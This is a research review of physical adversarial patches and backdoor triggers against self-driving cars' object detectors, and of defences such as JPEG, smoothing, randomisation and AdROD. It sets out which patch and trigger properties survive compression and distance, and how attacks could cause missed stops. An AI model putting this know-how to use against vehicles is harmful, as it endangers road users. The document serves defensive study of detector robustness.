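An attacker who sticks a pattern on a stop sign can't control how large the sign appears in the detector's input. If software reduces the example camera's frame to 640 pixels wide, a sign 75 centimetres across is 21 pixels wide at 20 metres and 104 pixels at 4 metres. The pattern has to work over much of that range, after any resizing and compression. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any printed pattern could do this.

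### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that changes in distance would make attacks on road objects nearly harmless to self-driving cars. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs so that the detector YOLO would miss the signs, printed the images on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. A4 paper is much smaller than a road sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road.

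| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative gradient sign method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (searches for a small change that works) | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of the attacks made a visible difference, but YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections to suppress.

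The researchers then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one case, YOLO labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. Otherwise, altered and unaltered prints gave similar results. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could ignore such occasional errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

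These attacks were weak. Each pattern was optimized for one digital image, with no allowance for other distances or angles, and the researchers acknowledge that their method was inefficient because it also targeted detector outputs unrelated to the stop sign. Distance also doesn't always weaken an attack. In one of their tests, the fast gradient sign method became more effective against a traffic-sign classifier as distance increased. Recognition of the altered signs fell from 47% to 7%, while recognition of unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. The researchers attribute this to the coarser patterns produced by attacking the classifier.

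Evtimov and colleagues made posters and stickers that caused classifiers to misread real stop signs from several distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, in which they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Evtimov and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

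Lu and colleagues objected mainly to the resizing. Evtimov and colleagues cropped each frame to the sign and resized the crop to 32×32 pixels, so the sign filled the classifier's input at every distance. A detector receives the whole frame, in which the sign grows as the car approaches, and the detector's boxes rarely fit the sign exactly. A pattern therefore has to work at many sizes and positions. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown this, but they did not claim it was impossible.

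*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) used posters and stickers to hide objects from YOLO v2 at up to 30 feet (9 metres), indoors and outdoors. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) used expectation over transformation, which optimises one pattern over many simulated views, to make a stop sign that Faster R-CNN detected as a person. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the sign worked reasonably well from different distances and angles.

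These results show that such patterns exist, but not whether they endanger a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave moving vehicles to later work. Nine metres is about the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h if it brakes hard after a half-second delay, so a faster car would have to detect the sign from beyond the tested range.

### Why a large printed pattern survives

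A printed pattern can have high contrast. If it makes one half of an 8×8 JPEG block 100 grey levels brighter than the other, the main coefficient is about 360. At quality 50, JPEG rounds that coefficient to a multiple of 11, which changes it by at most 5.5, or 1.5%, whereas the same compression erases the faint checkerboard described earlier. Averaging also leaves large areas of a single colour almost unchanged.

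An attack pattern starts to fail when its parts become too small for the image to resolve. The table applies the pinhole formula to a 75-centimetre sign with a pattern of 5-centimetre squares, using the 60° example camera.

| Distance | Sign, 1280-pixel image | Square, 1280-pixel image | Sign, 640-pixel image | Square, 640-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 42 | 2.8 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 12 m | 69 | 4.6 | 35 | 2.3 |
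| 8 m | 104 | 6.9 | 52 | 3.5 |
| 4 m | 208 | 13.9 | 104 | 6.9 |

Halving the image width halves the distance at which the squares blur together, but it also halves the sign's width in pixels. Downsampling therefore helps only if the detector can still recognise the sign at a resolution too low for the pattern to hide it. Even then, the protection ends once the car is close enough for the squares to show up in the downsampled image.

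Attackers can also make their patterns coarser. Zhu and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels when optimising their transferable patches. Without this penalty, the patches were weaker against Faster R-CNN, whose mAP under attack was 37.8% instead of 29.3%. The penalty made little difference on two other detectors.

Patches optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN also worked on SSD, which was not used in the optimisation. They lowered its mAP to 32.1%, compared with 56.9% with plain grey patches. However, these figures come from digital images in which the patch always covered the same fraction of the object. Zhu and colleagues report high success rates for their printed patches outdoors and indoors, but they give no figures or distances.

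### JPEG against patches on road objects

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct test of compression. They digitally added patches to photographs of stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars, then ran a small YOLOv5 detector on the images. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, misclassified it or placed its box badly. They took their JPEG settings from Guo and colleagues, who used quality 75. The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the ten patches. RP2 (from Eykholt and colleagues), FTE and SysAdv are published methods for making stop-sign patches.

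| Object and patch | No defence | JPEG | Local smoothing | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 49.0 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1 | 80.8 | 64.4 | 18.7 | 21.8 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv with smooth texture | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
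| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 76.5 | 35.1 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, patch in fixed position | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

Across all ten patches, JPEG lowered the success rate by an average of less than one percentage point. The largest reduction was 4.3 points, and three patches succeeded slightly more often with JPEG than without it. JPEG also reduced the detector's accuracy on ordinary COCO photographs without patches, lowering AP50 from 56.2% to 53.7%.

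The small rises don't show that compression strengthened those patches. The COCO test contained 256 stop signs, so the 2.3-point rise for SysAdv amounts to about six signs. JPEG compression also lowered the detector's recall on ordinary photographs from 51.5% to 49.2%, and the success rate counts every missed sign, even if compression caused the miss.

These fixed patches survived compression even though they were computed with no knowledge of JPEG. The faint perturbations in the early purification experiments usually survived only when the attacker knew about the compression. Stronger compression might have weakened the patches more, as it did with Tae and Lee's patch on a robot's gripper, but in a car it would also make the detector miss more real pedestrians and cyclists.

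Smoothing removed more of the attack than JPEG did, but lowered AP50 to 47.2%. It works by suppressing areas with strong local contrast, and it slightly increased the success of the smooth-textured patch. Before smoothing, that patch was only about half as effective as the ordinary version, so avoiding fine texture may weaken an attack. Adversarial training protected stop signs well but did little or nothing for people, which suggests that the detector learned to resist particular patches on a particular object.

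### How far away a printed patch works

Wu and colleagues also printed a SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove towards the sign from 20 metres away. The table shows how often the patch fooled the undefended detector.

| Distance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | no effect |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

Beyond 12 metres, the camera could not capture the pattern well enough for it to work, although the detector could still find the sign. This supports part of Lu and colleagues' 2017 argument. But their experiments suggested that a pattern would work only in a narrow range of distances, whereas this one worked in every frame over a 4-metre stretch and in most frames over the 4 metres before that.

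The decline at very short range has a different cause. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the optimisation, which included few close-ups. An attacker could fix this by adding more, but a pattern that has to work at more sizes may become weaker at each size.

The mix of sizes matters because an approaching car sees a sign at small sizes for much longer than at large ones. On a steady approach from 20 to 4 metres, half the frames come from beyond 12 metres, where the sign appears between a fifth and a third of its final size. If an attacker sampled all sizes equally during optimisation, only a sixth of the samples would cover that half of the approach. According to Wu and colleagues, RP2 samples sizes equally, while SysAdv uses a distribution taken from real driving. Wang, Luo and colleagues introduced SysAdv in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

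Wu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker should optimise patches for higher-resolution images. In a third-party vehicle-security challenge, a car drove at 20 km/h while its camera recorded ten frames a second. The camera's wide view made the sign appear smaller than in the private-road test, so they prepared one patch at 640×640 pixels and another at 1280×1280.

| Patch optimised at | No defence | AdROD, always on | AdROD, on demand |
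|---|---|---|---|
| 640×640 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| 1280×1280 | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

The higher resolution gave no clear advantage. The percentages match whole numbers of frames if there were 32 frames for the first patch and 29 for the second. In that case, one frame changes a rate by about three points. The differences are too small to establish which resolution is better for an attacker, but the results do show that a printed pattern optimised on fairly small images can work on a moving car.

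### Comparing detectors trained on shuffled pixels

AdROD, the defence Wu and colleagues propose, divides the image into 4×4 blocks and shuffles the pixels within each one, separately for red, green and blue. Somewhat like downsampling, this keeps each block's average colour but loses its internal detail.

Shuffling failed as plain preprocessing. On a detector that had never trained on shuffled images, it lowered AP50 from 56.2% to 13.2% and raised the SysAdv patch's success rate from 72.8% to 83.4%. AdROD therefore trains its detectors to detect objects in shuffled images. A random vector determines how to shuffle the pixels, and a second network, called a HyperNetwork, uses the same vector to calculate small changes to the detector's weights. Each new vector thus produces a new shuffle and a detector suited to it. The training uses only ordinary images, with no adversarial patches.

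The always-on version, AdROD-I, runs ten of these detectors on each frame. Each gives an objectness score, which expresses how likely an object is to be present. A patch designed for one detector rarely hides an object from all ten, so the scores tend to vary more for patched objects than for harmless false alarms. AdROD-I measures this variance, which is 0.16 if five detectors give a patched sign 0.9 and five give it 0.1, but zero if all ten give a harmless shape 0.4. AdROD-I keeps confident detections, adds weak ones with high variance and merges the result with the original detector's boxes.

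Both kinds of variation were necessary. Against SysAdv, changing only the shuffle reduced the attack's success to 49.8% and changing only the weights reduced it to 61.3%, while changing both reduced it to 19.5%. AP50 also fell to 42.4% when the system accepted every detector's boxes, but the rule based on disagreement brought it back up to 54.1%, slightly higher than with JPEG.

The drawback of AdROD-I is that it takes 13 times as long as the bare detector, processing only 5.4 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier. The on-demand version, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a simple tracker. If a tracked object disappears abruptly for three frames, it runs the generated detectors one at a time until they recover the object. AdROD-II adds about 3% to the running time when idle and averages 13.9 frames a second under attack. In the private-road test, the printed patch succeeded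 in an average of 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

Wu and colleagues also tested digital patches from an adaptive attacker who knew everything about AdROD except the random vectors. The best of these patches succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the patch designed without accounting for the defence.

This is encouraging, but the adaptive attacks may have been poorly optimised. A patch optimised against ten generated detectors at once fooled even the undefended detector only 22 to 33% of the time. A separate attempt to reduce the detectors' disagreement weakened the attack on AdROD at every setting tried, although an attacker could leave that step out. A better search might therefore find stronger patches, just as Athalye and colleagues found stronger attacks against many of the defences they tested.

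### Random resizing on openpilot

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested image processing on openpilot's driving network and on a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector. The researchers applied the attack patterns digitally to recorded frames rather than printing them. In the openpilot test, they altered the area around the vehicle ahead to distort the network's estimate of the distance to that vehicle.

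They compared a median filter, rounding colours to fewer bits, and randomisation, which can include random resizing, padding and noise. The table gives average errors in metres under Auto-PGD, a strong version of projected gradient descent, and under random noise. A negative error means the network placed the vehicle too close.

| Processing | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 0–20 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
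|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Median filter | 25.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Fewer bits | 28.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −2.6 |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −21.3 | 4.5 | −24.2 |

At close range, randomisation reduced the error from 34.5 to 5.0 metres. With randomisation, the error was 4.5 metres even when the input contained only random noise, so most of the remaining error probably came from the defence itself. At 60 to 80 metres, randomisation made the network underestimate the distance by more than 20 metres with or without an attack, which could cause a car to brake hard for no reason.

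Chen and colleagues suggest that random changes destroy the few pixels that a distant vehicle occupies. Resizing also changes the vehicle's apparent size, an important clue to its distance. By the pinhole formula, a 10% error in size shifts the distance estimate by 1 metre at 10 metres and 7 metres at 70. This would help explain why the error grows with distance. A fixed resizer causes less trouble because the network can learn its scale during training.

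On stop signs, the median filter's benefit depended on the type of attack pattern. It raised AP50 from 72.7% to 85.5% under the fast gradient sign method, which changes individual pixels, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% under RP2, which makes sticker-like patterns. Randomisation lowered AP50 under RP2 to 87.4%. The median filter results fit the explanation that filtering removes fine patterns and leaves large ones.

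However, the stop-sign attacks may have been badly tuned. Random noise lowered AP50 to 70.5%, while Auto-PGD, which is supposed to be much stronger, lowered it only to 95.1%. The study also used fixed attacks, so even where filtering and randomisation worked, they might not stop an attacker who expected them.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker can also make a pattern survive by planting a backdoor, which trains the detector to respond to that pattern. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls training. Its method adds a penalty whenever the detector correctly recognises an object carrying a trigger, usually a plain blue square with sides a tenth as long as the object's shorter side. The trained detector works almost normally on other objects but either misses objects with the trigger or gives them the label the attacker chose.

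Researchers tested JPEG compression as a defence against a backdoor in two detectors, FCOS and DINO. At quality 25, which they consider the most favourable setting for the defence, the detectors still gave the attacker's label to more than 60% of objects with the trigger. No setting removed much of the backdoor without greatly reducing mAP. A plain coloured square has little fine detail for JPEG to discard, and the attack also worked well with green, red and yellow squares.

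Physical triggers worked less reliably than digital ones in attacks that made detectors miss traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues report success rates of 93 to 98% with digital triggers at fixed positions and 60 to 85% with physical triggers, depending on the detector. The physical test used a different set of photographs, so printing and camera effects may not account for the whole difference.

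Downsampling could limit the range of a small trigger more than JPEG does. On a 75-centimetre sign, the blue square would be 7.5 centimetres wide. The smallest trigger that the researchers used spanned four pixels. The square would span four pixels at 62 metres in the example camera's full image, but only at 10 metres after the image is reduced to 640 pixels in width. Four pixels is not a proven minimum, though, and an attacker who controls training could use a larger square or train the detector on compressed and resized triggers. The JPEG experiment did not include such an adaptive attacker.

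### From missed frames to missed stops

A car can miss a sign in many frames and still stop for it. Wu and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Wang, Luo and colleagues, report that a traffic violation requires detection to fail over a sustained series of frames. How long the failure must last depends on the rule that turns detections into braking.

In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the car starts to slow down once it detects the stop sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, as the printed one did. At 20 frames a second, the car records about 14 frames over that stretch at 20 km/h and seven at 40 km/h. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least three detections would be 62% at the lower speed and 18% at the higher one, ignoring the requirement that two be consecutive. Real frames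 are not independent, because neighbouring views look alike, but the example shows why the same patch is more dangerous to a faster car.

However, the printed patch had no effect beyond 12 metres. A car at 40 km/h would record about 14 more frames between 20 and 12 metres, which should be enough to trigger braking. If it started braking 18 metres from the sign, it could stop by decelerating at about 3.5 metres per second squared, half the rate assumed earlier for hard braking. Under this rule, the patch from the private-road test would probably take effect too late to cause a missed stop.

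In the simulation, the undefended car did miss stops, and it missed more at higher speeds. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half at one setting where the patch's brightness partly matched the surroundings. Even when the brightness matched fully, it missed more than 10%. The simulated patch presumably hid the sign over more of the approach than the printed one did, or the detector first recognised the sign later. The simulation therefore shows what a patch with enough range could do, but it doesn't show that the printed patch had that range.

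Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II missed on rare occasions, and more often when the detector ran only five to ten times a second. AdROD-II has to detect and track a sign before it can detect that the sign has disappeared, and at high speed it has fewer frames to do this. If the patch hides the sign continuously from the moment it comes into view, AdROD-II may never switch on.

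The undefended car's missed stops depended mainly on its driving speed and hardly changed with the number of frames its detector processed each second. Shrinking images to process more frames would therefore have helped little in this simulation, since the patch fooled the detector in most of the extra frames too.

Whether an attack works on a real road also depends on how long the car keeps a detected sign in memory. A patch that starts to work at 12 metres can't undo earlier detections if the car stores a stop sign until it has driven past, but the patch could make the car drive on if the car cancels the stop when it no longer detects the sign. Outsiders usually can't inspect these rules in the commercial sign-recognition systems that Wang, Xie and colleagues studied in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), so a detector's frame-by-frame success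 rate is not enough to predict whether a particular car will stop.
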